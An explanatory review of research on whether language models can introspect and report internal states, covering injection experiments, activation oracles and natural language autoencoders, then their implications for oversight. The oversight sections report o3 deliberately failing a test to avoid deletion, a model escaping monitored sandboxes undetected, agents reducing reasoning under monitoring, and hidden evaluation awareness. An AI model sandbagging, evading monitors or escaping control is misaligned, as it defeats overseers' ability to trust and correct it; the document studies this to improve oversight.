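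Two controls make the result more convincing. Writing the concept's word into the text at that position, without any injection, left accuracy low, so the models weren't just picking out the odd word. Injecting random directions of the same size put accuracy below the guessing rate, so the models don't respond equally to every disturbance. Lindsey found the same with Opus 4.1, which noticed concepts much more easily than random directions. A model that detects a disturbance may not be able to tell which concept is present, but detection does seem to depend on the disturbance resembling something the model could represent.

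Zou and colleagues then found a group of 32 attention heads (separate units within attention) in the middle layers that affects whether the model reports a position or says "none", and one or two heads in a later layer that affect which position it reports. To show that the roles differ, they combined the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model named the position from the later heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the first group's run in 3% to 5%.

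When the researchers reset the middle-layer heads to their normal outputs, the models answered "none" much more often, even though the later heads still carried the location. A "none" answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. The researchers produced this state artificially, but something like it may occur naturally for concepts that models detect poorly. Concepts the models located well changed the middle-layer heads only slightly more than poorly detected ones did (8% to 22% more on one measure), but the heads picked up those changes 20% to 80% more strongly.

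### Tampering or a strange prompt

A model may detect an abnormal state without detecting that someone has altered its activations. Lindsey's experiment could not separate the two, because every trial was either normal or injected. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt began with instructions to be obsessed with a concept, such as "Everything is about sushi." If a model detects tampering specifically, rather than any abnormal state, it should not report an injected thought in these trials.

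Gemma-3-27B claimed an injection in 11% of trials with a real one, 48% of trials with the obsessive prompt, and none of the normal trials. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-3-32B also mistook the prompt for an injection. Singh and colleagues then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one version of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered like this:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
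|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Added the obsessive prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, and for practical purposes it is. When Llama's output indicated that something had happened, it labelled the event an injected thought 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after an obsessive prompt. The difference may reflect a slight ability to tell the two apart, but the results varied a lot between concepts, and the researchers had picked the layer and strength that gave the best accuracy.

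They conclude that success in the original experiment may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They also argue that even perfect detection wouldn't show that a model monitors itself. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew too large could detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own processing.

That is a strong objection to calling the ability self-awareness, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that models can notice an internal change. A page of instructions to think only about sushi presumably does make sushi prominent in a model's activations, so a model that reports something unusual is partly right, though it has mistaken the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. Zou and colleagues go further and count detecting an internal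 anomaly as introspective, provided that the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it into words.

Models that accept images also confuse injected concepts with what is in the image. Gemma-3-27B reported the injected concept as an object in a blank image in 23% of trials at the injection strength where it named injected thoughts best, and in 51% at twice that strength. It correctly named the thought in 35% of trials with a blank image but only 3% when the image showed an unrelated object, under slightly more lenient scoring than in the earlier table. Lindsey had better results with text. When a concept was injected over the words of a sentence, Opus 4.1 could sometimes name the concept and still copy the sentence correctly.

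### A large null result

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found that eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters did not detect changes to their activations. Ferrara altered the activations while the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked the models whether anything in their computation had changed. Detection was scored as the probability that the answer from a randomly chosen altered run was closer to "yes" than the answer from a randomly chosen unaltered run, so guessing would score 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the score was 0.5007.

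The information was nevertheless in the activations. In the two models Ferrara examined most closely, probes could tell altered from unaltered runs with 96% and 75% accuracy, and probes on the last layer before the answer made no mistakes on new examples. A copy of one model trained to report such changes got all 200 test trials right, so the test can detect the ability when a model has it. Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the verbal report.

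Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that Ferrara could score. A constant answer scores exactly 0.5 whatever the model has registered, so the null result doesn't show that the model registered nothing. Its stated confidence, however, was lower after an alteration and gave a score of 0.647. A forced choice between two runs, or the probability of each answer, might have revealed more than the yes-or-no answers did. The probes had also been trained on labelled examples that the untrained models were not given.

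Ferrara also altered the activations differently, by scaling them, setting them to zero, adding noise or replacing them. Most of these changes don't correspond to any concept. It isn't surprising that small models failed to report this kind of damage, since Opus 4.1 and the models of Zou and colleagues responded poorly to random directions. The study is good evidence that a supervisor can't discover such damage by asking these small models about it, but much weaker evidence about whether large models can report injected concepts.

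### From injected states to ordinary ones

The localization results hold up best under the controls, because a bias towards "yes" can't produce them and they don't depend on another model's judgement of a free-form reply. They show that information about where an injection occurred can influence the answers of models with as few as 4 billion parameters. The same bias can't explain the comparison of strengths either, but that result comes from a single model. Some large models probably do detect injections when asked a yes-or-no question, but an unknown share of their claims comes from a readiness to agree with questions about injected thoughts. Correct naming has the least support. Only one of six models, Gemma-3-27B, did better than its own first-word answers, and only Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Claude, because nobody else can alter Claude's activations.

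These abilities may not carry over to the states a model gets into by itself. Injections are often very large. In the experiment with pictures, the added pattern was a fifth as long as the activation in Gemma but 1.3 times as long in Qwen3.5-35B, and the injections into Mamba-3 and Nemotron were eight times the average length. Injections also add a concept that nothing in the text calls for. A mechanism that detects anomalies might catch every injection and still miss ordinary states. For example, the count a model uses to decide where to break a line fits its context, so it would not register as an anomaly.

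Models also seem less likely to volunteer that they have detected something than to say so when prompted. Without explaining the experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies gave any sign that the model had noticed the injected concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use, because nobody told the model to look for injected thoughts. The experimenter put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident, which it could have inferred from the text alone. But when the experimenter also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state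 as well as the visible text. Injection worked best at an earlier layer here than in the injected-thoughts experiment, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms, and success at one doesn't reliably predict success at the other.

A better test would use two states that are both normal in the same text. After "She sat down by the bank", a model might represent the bank as a riverbank or a building. Researchers could shift the activations from one reading to the other, by no more than the natural difference between them, and ask the model which meaning it was representing. Because both states are normal, detecting an anomaly would not help the model answer, and a correct answer would have to come from the content of the state.

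## Teaching models to describe their internal states

People get better at sorting and naming smells when they practise with consistent labels. Researchers have tried to help models in similar ways, by showing a model labelled examples of its own states, teaching it a new word, or training a second model to translate its activations into English.

### Labels taught by example

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested whether models can learn to score their own activations. They used short sentences about moral and immoral conduct and produced the scores like this:

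1. Choose a layer of the model and a direction w in its activations.
2. Run a sentence through the model and average the activations over all its tokens to get h.
3. Score the sentence 1 if w · h is above the median for the whole set, and 0 if it isn't.

The model then read a series of sentences with their scores and predicted the score of a new one. The instructions described the score as a measure of brain activation but didn't specify the direction, so the model had to work out the pattern from the examples. Random guessing would be right half the time.

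One of the directions was the one that best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were *principal components*, directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and most of these have no clear meaning. Llama 3.1 8B learned the moral direction fastest and scored it most accurately. It also partly learned the principal components, but did worse on those with less variance. A simple classifier with direct access to the activations did much better than the model on every component, so the activations contained information that the model failed to use.

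In a related task, the model had to write a sentence that would get a particular score. Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on the chosen direction by the average effect on all the directions they measured. This ratio averaged above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512. They concluded that the model can control between 32 and 128 dimensions of its 4,096-dimensional activations. The estimate is rough because they tested no components between 32 and 128, and it covers the model's ability to control its activations, not its ability to report them.

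The bigger problem is that the scores depend on the sentences. A reader who knew nothing about activations might notice that sentences about stealing get a 0 and predict the scores quite well. The model's success with the moral direction is therefore weak evidence that it reads its own state, and its failure with later components may only mean that the pattern is hard to find in the sentences. Ji-An and colleagues don't claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. A useful check would be to give the same sentences and scores to a different model. If the original model can read its own activations, it should do better than the other one.

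*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different check, in which the researchers kept the text the same and injected a hidden state that stood for the opposite belief. A model that only classified the wording should have given the same label as before, but the labels shifted with the injected state. The labels therefore depend on what happens inside the model. This doesn't quite show that the model monitors its state, because the injection may have changed how the model understood the sentence, and a model that only classified sentences would then change its label too.

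### New words

A score of 0 or 1 gives very little information about a state. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught a model new words and then asked it to explain them. They added one new token at a time to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and trained only the token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model.

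For each concept they used 2,100 examples. Each was a question followed by a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, and an answer that showed the concept. The seven concepts included flattery, wrong answers and answers of a single sentence. None of the examples defined the word. They measured success as the share of a gap that the new word closed:

share closed = (score with the new word − normal score) ÷ (score of the training answers − normal score)

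Then they asked Gemma what the word meant. Gemma described answers of the wrong-answer type as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To test a description, they replaced the new word in the request with it and measured the same share again. They call this *plug-in evaluation*.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
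| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

A long description usually works nearly as well as the word itself, but a single synonym usually doesn't. The exception is the word for frequent use of "like". Gemma followed it perfectly but could not explain it well, even though it would have been easy to explain in English.

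Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, condensed the answers into one description. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based its description of "like" on how often the word appeared in Gemma's answers, rather than on anything those answers stated about it. If so, even 32% overstates how well Gemma could explain the word.

A description can also pass the plug-in test without meaning anything to a person. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that meant single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. It also cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, and it would have scored much lower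 in a test with a human listener.

People could already describe all seven concepts. The team also trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property with no ordinary name. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers had this property, compared with 28% when Gemma was given five examples instead. So a model can learn to use a word for a concept that people would struggle to define.

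The same method could supply words for a model's own states. The speculative post *LLMs might have subjective experiences, but no concepts for them* suggests that models may lack these words because they learn their concepts from human text, and that training might teach them the words. Researchers could train a new token on passages that put a model into a particular state, ask the model to explain the token, and test whether a person can use the explanation to sort new passages.

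### Activation oracles

Instead of teaching the model itself, researchers can train a translator. An *activation oracle* is a copy of a model with extra training in answering questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt with a question, such as whether a text is positive, and a placeholder token. After the oracle's second layer, they add the saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

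h(new) = h + |h| · v / |v|

The bars stand for length, so the formula scales the added activation to the same length as the one already there. The oracle then generates an answer in ordinary text.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answered questions about hidden instructions that another copy of the model was following. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activation. The last task needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

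Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the models. Because the models could have said the word, the test shows that an oracle can reveal what a model is withholding, but doesn't show that it can express what a model is unable to put into words.

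The oracle did less well with facts about invented people. The researchers trained models on biographies of people such as "Maria Silva", then gave the oracle only the activations for a person's name and asked about her favourite food or sport. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, while the models themselves were right more than 80% of the time when asked directly. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

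An oracle will usually give an answer even when it has little information. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested five ways of estimating how reliable four oracles' answers were on the secret-word task. The best was to list the possible words and have the oracle score each one. This also made all four oracles more accurate, much as a list of names helps people identify smells. In both cases, some of the improvement must come from having fewer answers to choose from.

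The oracle might also be guessing from the words in the text instead of reading the model's state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tests for this by giving the oracle activations for the same tokens in different contexts. If its answers change correctly with the context, it must be using information in the activations besides the tokens.

Even a perfect oracle would show only that English has words for the original model's states and that the obstacle is the model's access to them. It would not show that the model can report those states itself.

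### How natural language autoencoders work

Training an oracle with questions requires knowing the answers, and nobody knows them for most internal states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need those answers. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a text of up to about 500 tokens, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have contained a good deal of information about the original.

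Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of |h − R(z)|²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to a length of 1, z is the verbalizer's text, and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The steps are these:

1. Collect activations from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. Ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read the text that led to each activation and write what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Claude never sees the activation.
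3. Train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
4. Have the verbalizer write several texts for each new activation, and reward it for the ones that the reconstructor turns into the closest match.
5. Train the reconstructor on the same texts, and repeat.

Steps 2 and 3 are a *warm start*. Without them, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. During step 4, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to the summaries.

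Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start reached 0.3 to 0.4. Full training reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, so the texts were enough to recover 60% to 80% of the variance.

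The verbalizer's texts can be informative. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbalizer's text at the line break mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The model then ended that line with "rabbit". In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave a verbalizer the difference between the activations of a secret-word model and the original model. The verbalizer recovered the secret word for most of the models they tried.

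### Rebuilding activations from false statements

The texts also contain many false statements. The text about the couplet, for example, quoted lines that weren't in the prompt. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models, and found that between 76% and 93% of the verbalizers' claims had no support in the original text or contradicted it. Yet a separate model that read only the verbalizer's text could pick the true continuation of the original from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

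In one example, a sentence in the data gave a performer's stage name and real name. The verbalizer wrote that "his actual full name is Kristopher Ellis" and then gave other names, all wrong. But a reader would correctly gather that the sentence was about somebody's real name.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is built into the method. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from text that identifies it, even if the text doesn't explain what the activation does. They imagine a text that lists apologetic words that trigger the state, such as "sorry", and also claims that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The list may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with a false one that points to the same region, would hardly change the score.

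A high reconstruction score can't guarantee that a verbalizer's text is true, because the reconstructor can learn to decode words that are consistently wrong. Denamganaï (2026) proves a general version of this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. If a verbalizer consistently swapped the meanings of its words, writing "dog" for "cat" and so on, and its reconstructor learned to swap them back, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person who read the text in the ordinary way would be misled.

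Researchers have tested in Qwen2.5-7B how much an autoencoder's reconstruction depends on whether its statements are true. They trained one autoencoder normally and another with a changed warm start, for which Claude wrote statements that were related to the text but false. Claude later judged whether the verbalizers' statements were plausible, meaning that they fitted the text.

| | Normal start | Implausible start |
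|---|---|---|
| Variance recovered after the warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variance recovered after full training | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the implausible start rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The normal autoencoder's statements also became less plausible as its reconstructions improved. These results strongly support Šekrst and Geld.

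The reconstructor nearly always had some true information, because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it was supposed to write only false statements. Removing the paragraph about that word ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affects it. The reconstruction may therefore have depended mostly on a few true words. The false statements may have helped too, since they were usually on a related theme.

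In another version, Claude ended every summary with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer dropped this sentence within 100 rounds of training, because a sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help to tell activations apart. Training therefore removes false statements that carry no information, but it doesn't discourage false statements that help to distinguish activations.

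These results come from a small model, and larger models seem to do better. In the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 24% of claims about details. A claim that doesn't fit the text may still be true of the activation. If a passage is about Korean royal records and the verbalizer wrongly says it mentions a particular king, the model may have been predicting that king's name as the next words, though convenience alone doesn't justify assuming so.

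Lek and colleagues propose changing what the training rewards. The reconstructor's best guess is the average of all the activations that fit the text, and some true information doesn't change that average. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. The text "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is still zero, so the guess doesn't improve. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also gets a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, "east or west" helps by ruling out north. In three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness with a smaller increase in unsupported claims. They acknowledge that it can still reward false statements.

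### Changing the text to change the behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof that a text is true. They recommend reading the texts for repeated themes and checking each finding by other means. Their best checks are causal. In the couplet experiment, they edited the verbalizer's text so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "carrots" became "cheese" and "habit" became "house". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

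Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

h(new) = h + α · |h| · Δ / |Δ|

where α sets the strength. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". It ended it with "mouse" or "house" instead, though the change worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

Adding "mouse" to an activation might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's texts did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in those texts and added the difference to the activation at the end of the formula. This made the model give odd numbers much more often than adding a random vector did. The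 edit mentioned no number that the model could have copied.

Šekrst and Geld accept these results but say that they support the intervention, not the reconstruction score. The reward experiment shows that a state affects the model's choice, but that state might be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer. Changing any of these could have the same effect.

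The experiment also may not show that the verbalizer read the state correctly. The change to the activation comes from the reconstructor, which might produce a useful "penalty minus reward" vector from almost any text containing those words. In that case, the experiment would show only that the reconstructor connects words to the right directions. Researchers could check by making the same edit in a text about an unrelated activation. If the resulting vector worked just as well, the result would not depend on what the original text said about the state.

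The team also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims on a related theme harmed it more than deleting unrelated false claims. This suggests some pressure towards truth, but the differences were noisy, and Šekrst and Geld point out that closeness to the theme would explain them equally well. All the claims were about the text, not about what the model was doing.

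Šekrst and Geld suggest testing each claim about a state's role separately. A researcher would edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. She should mark the claim as unverified if the reconstruction stays the same. Otherwise, she can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also evaluates claims individually, and compares the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer to an independent one.

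### Can a reader tell a true account from a near miss?

Denamganaï tested the texts much as Lantz and Stefflre tested descriptions of colours. For each of about 95 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-3-12B, he had a true account of the conversation and several false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. A language model judge ranked the accounts using only the verbalizer's text. A score of 0% means the judge did no better than with a text from the wrong conversation, and 100% means it ranked the accounts perfectly.

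The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the verbalizer's text, and between 92% and 100% when it read the conversation itself. It scored 19% with an activation oracle's answer and at most 7% with the words from the logit lens. But when the task was only to find which conversation an account described, methods based on Qwen's autoencoder scored 58% to 74%. The texts therefore resemble the answers of someone who can say that a smell is fruity but not whether it is lemon or lime.

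These results come from wrong or missing details in the verbalizer's texts, not from a private code between verbalizer and reconstructor. The words mostly have their ordinary meanings. A reconstructor that had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer did just as well with that verbalizer's texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

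Denamganaï also tested a fact about the model's own processing, whether a hint had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. He determined this by running the same questions without the hint. A probe could read it from the activation, but the verbalizers' texts never mentioned the hint, and the judge could recover little from them. English has words for "it followed the hint", so vocabulary wasn't the obstacle. However, the probe learned from labelled examples, while the verbalizer had to choose what to mention, and the activation oracle got only a general request for a description. An oracle asked directly about the hint might do better.

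### Recovering 60–80% of the variance through text

The autoencoder can recover 60% to 80% of the variance in a model's activations from text, while the J-space, the part made of patterns for words the model is ready to say, never accounts for more than 10%. These figures come from different models and measure different things. The J-space figure is the share of an activation that a few word patterns reproduce when added together. The autoencoder's figure is how much better a trained model can guess the activation from several hundred tokens of text than by always giving the average.

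Suppose a model has only two possible activations, one for recipes and one for letters, which differ in all 4,096 numbers. A reconstructor given the word "recipe" can produce the right activation every time, so the fraction of variance explained is 1. But the model's own pattern for the word "recipe" might make up only 5% of that activation. The reconstructor supplies the other 95%, which isn't in the word, because it has learned which activation goes with "recipe".

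In the extreme case, a text that just quoted the prompt would let anyone with the model recover all the variance, but it would explain nothing. The verbalizers sometimes quote the prompt, though they can't quote all of it, because the training prompts were longer than the texts they may write. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model could put 60% to 80% of its internal state into words, or that the verbalizer has done so.

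The missing 20% to 40% of the variance could still be important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor, a secret phrase that makes it misbehave, might be unable to state the phrase even though other methods can detect it. If the backdoor accounted for very little of the variance, a verbalizer could leave it out and still account for almost as much of the variance.

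## What unspoken distinctions mean for overseeing AI

Supervisors of AI systems can't run a translator on every activation, so they mostly read what a model writes, or have another model read it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests new models before their release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. If a model acts on distinctions that don't reach its text, a supervisor who relies on the text may miss something important. The argument runs as follows:

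1. Supervisors rely on models' verbal explanations to find out why the models act as they do.
2. Some distinctions that guide a model's actions don't appear in its explanations.
3. Some of those distinctions matter for safety.
4. So if a model doesn't mention a concern, that is only weak evidence that there is none.

All of this also applies to distinctions that a model could put into words but withholds or doesn't mention. These are missing from the text too, although the remedies differ.

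### What supervisors rely on

Supervisors have other evidence besides what a model reports about its internal states. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, alongside ordinary security monitoring. *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts, also covers audits before release and investigations after an incident. If an investigator asks a model why it deleted a file last week, the answer is especially unreliable, because the model may have no access to the state it was in and can easily make up a plausible reason.

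Reasoning text is still useful for oversight. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The same action can have an innocent or a worrying cause. For example, an agent might delete a file to free up space or to hide a mistake.

Actions alone may also be getting less informative. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total, and comes from a pre-release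 version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

### How often models mention what influenced them

Researchers can measure how often a model acknowledges an influence by introducing the influence themselves. They ask a question with and without a misleading hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and they can check whether the model mentioned it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, only the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of the influenced cases, and neither the reasoning text nor the answer did in another 11.8%. A supervisor who saw only the answers would therefore have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of these cases.

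Hints are probably among the easiest influences for a model to report, because a hint is text that the model can look back at, and there is a common word for it. Models are much worse at reporting their own general habits. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models given only a description of a situation could hardly predict their own behaviour.

The second premise is therefore well supported, but no single figure describes how often models mention what influences them. A supervisor needs the rate for the kind of influence that worries her, but researchers have mostly measured it for planted hints.

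### How much a model's silence shows

The rate matters because it determines how much a supervisor can learn from silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concern is present in 2% of a model's tasks, and that the model never mentions a concern that isn't there. If m is the share of concerning tasks in which the model mentions the concern, Bayes' rule gives

P(concern | silence) = 0.02 × (1 − m) ÷ [0.02 × (1 − m) + 0.98]

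Out of 10,000 tasks, 200 involve the concern and 9,800 don't. If the model mentions it 60% of the time, it is silent in 80 of the 200, so 80 of the 9,880 silent tasks involve the concern, or about 0.8%. These are the results for several rates:

| How often the model mentions the concern when it is present | Concerning tasks with no mention | All tasks with no mention | Probability of a concern after silence |
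|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 9,810 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 80 | 9,880 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 190 | 9,990 | 1.9% |
| Never | 200 | 10,000 | 2.0% |

All of these probabilities are low, but in the last two rows that is only because the concern was present in just 5% of tasks. The supervisor knew almost as much before she read the text. If the concern had been present in 30% of tasks, silence would have lowered the probability only to about 29%.

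So the fourth step of the argument is too general. If models mentioned concerns as often as they acknowledge hints (88.2% of cases), silence would cut the probability of a concern from 2% to about 0.24%. Silence is weak evidence that a concern is absent only if models rarely mention that kind of concern, but a supervisor who doesn't know the rate should treat it as weak.

Reading more text doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose one model in fifty has some lasting bad motive, and a supervisor watches a model do ten tasks in which the motive would play a part. If a model with the motive has an independent 60% chance of mentioning it in each task, ten silent tasks reduce the probability that this model has it to about two in a million. But if there is a 20% chance that a model with the motive never mentions it, because it can't or because it won't, the probability stays above 0.4% however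 many tasks she watches. After the first few tasks, further silence adds little evidence, because a model that never mentions its motive would be silent anyway.

A rate measured in one model or situation also may not hold in another. In a study of smell naming, Hörberg and colleagues found that participants with larger vocabularies were more likely to give no answer, after controlling for their other test scores, perhaps because they avoided guessing. The oldest quarter of participants gave no answer about 58% of the time, compared with 37% for the youngest quarter, although both groups gave wrong names at the same rate. A blank answer depends on a person's willingness to guess as well as on what she knows. With models, supervision itself can change the rate. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote markedly less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

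### Unspoken awareness of a test

The best-documented unspoken distinction that matters for safety is between a test and real use. When a model recognizes that it is being tested, researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of this research by the think tank IAPS, cites Apollo Research's finding that advanced models can reliably tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It also describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test and found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test.

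Two of the methods for reading activations have found evaluation awareness that the model didn't mention. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in some tests of Claude's behaviour, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space while the model's output showed no suspicion. When the researchers deleted those patterns, the model sometimes showed new malicious behaviour, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognizing the test. However, deleting patterns can also make a model behave worse for other reasons, as happened with an untrained model in one of the paper's experiments on ethical reflection.

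The lens also picked up "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" in tests where the output contained nothing so explicit. The evidence is stronger for two models that researchers had trained to misbehave, because they knew the right answer in advance. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that had learned to get high scores from a flawed scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. Even so, someone who already knows the motive can easily find a fitting word in a long readout.

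Natural language autoencoders have passed a harder test, in which the investigator did not know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with an intentionally misaligned model. Agents with an autoencoder found the root cause more effectively than agents with other tools, and they could find it without seeing the data that had caused the problem.

The same team used autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers couldn't check the model's beliefs directly, so they checked whether the verbalizer's output changed as expected. It mentioned evaluation more often for transcripts of tests than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote a test to make it more realistic. They conclude that the method can identify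 unspoken evaluation awareness.

Those checks show that the verbalizer's output tracks something related to tests, but they don't quite show that it tracks a belief. Artificial scenarios differ from real ones in many ways, such as tidier details and more convenient temptations, and a model could represent those differences without concluding that anyone is testing it. The verbalizer might then add that conclusion itself. The J-lens result helps because it includes an intervention. If deleting the patterns for "fake" changes what the model does, those patterns do more than represent the text's style.

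Models sometimes express evaluation awareness outright, so none of this shows that they can't put it into words. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. A model that writes about tests in one run still has the words to do so in the next, so when it stays silent, it must be either not mentioning the distinction or withholding it.

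These audits also could not easily have found inexpressible distinctions. The J-lens looks for patterns tied to words the model is disposed to say, and a verbalizer can only write English, so both methods are good at finding what a model could have said. Inexpressible distinctions would tend to be missing from their results as well as from the model's own text, so we can't use the audits to estimate how common such distinctions are.

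### Does hard reasoning have to appear in the text?

A good reply to the whole argument is that models can perhaps leave small things unsaid, but a model planning something dangerous has to reason at length, and long reasoning has to pass through text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases this case on how language models work. A model computes each token in a fixed number of layers. Attention can bring in results from earlier positions, but only from lower layers, so it can't make a chain of dependent steps longer than the stack of layers. To continue the chain, the model has to write down an intermediate result, which then enters at the first layer and can pass through all of them.

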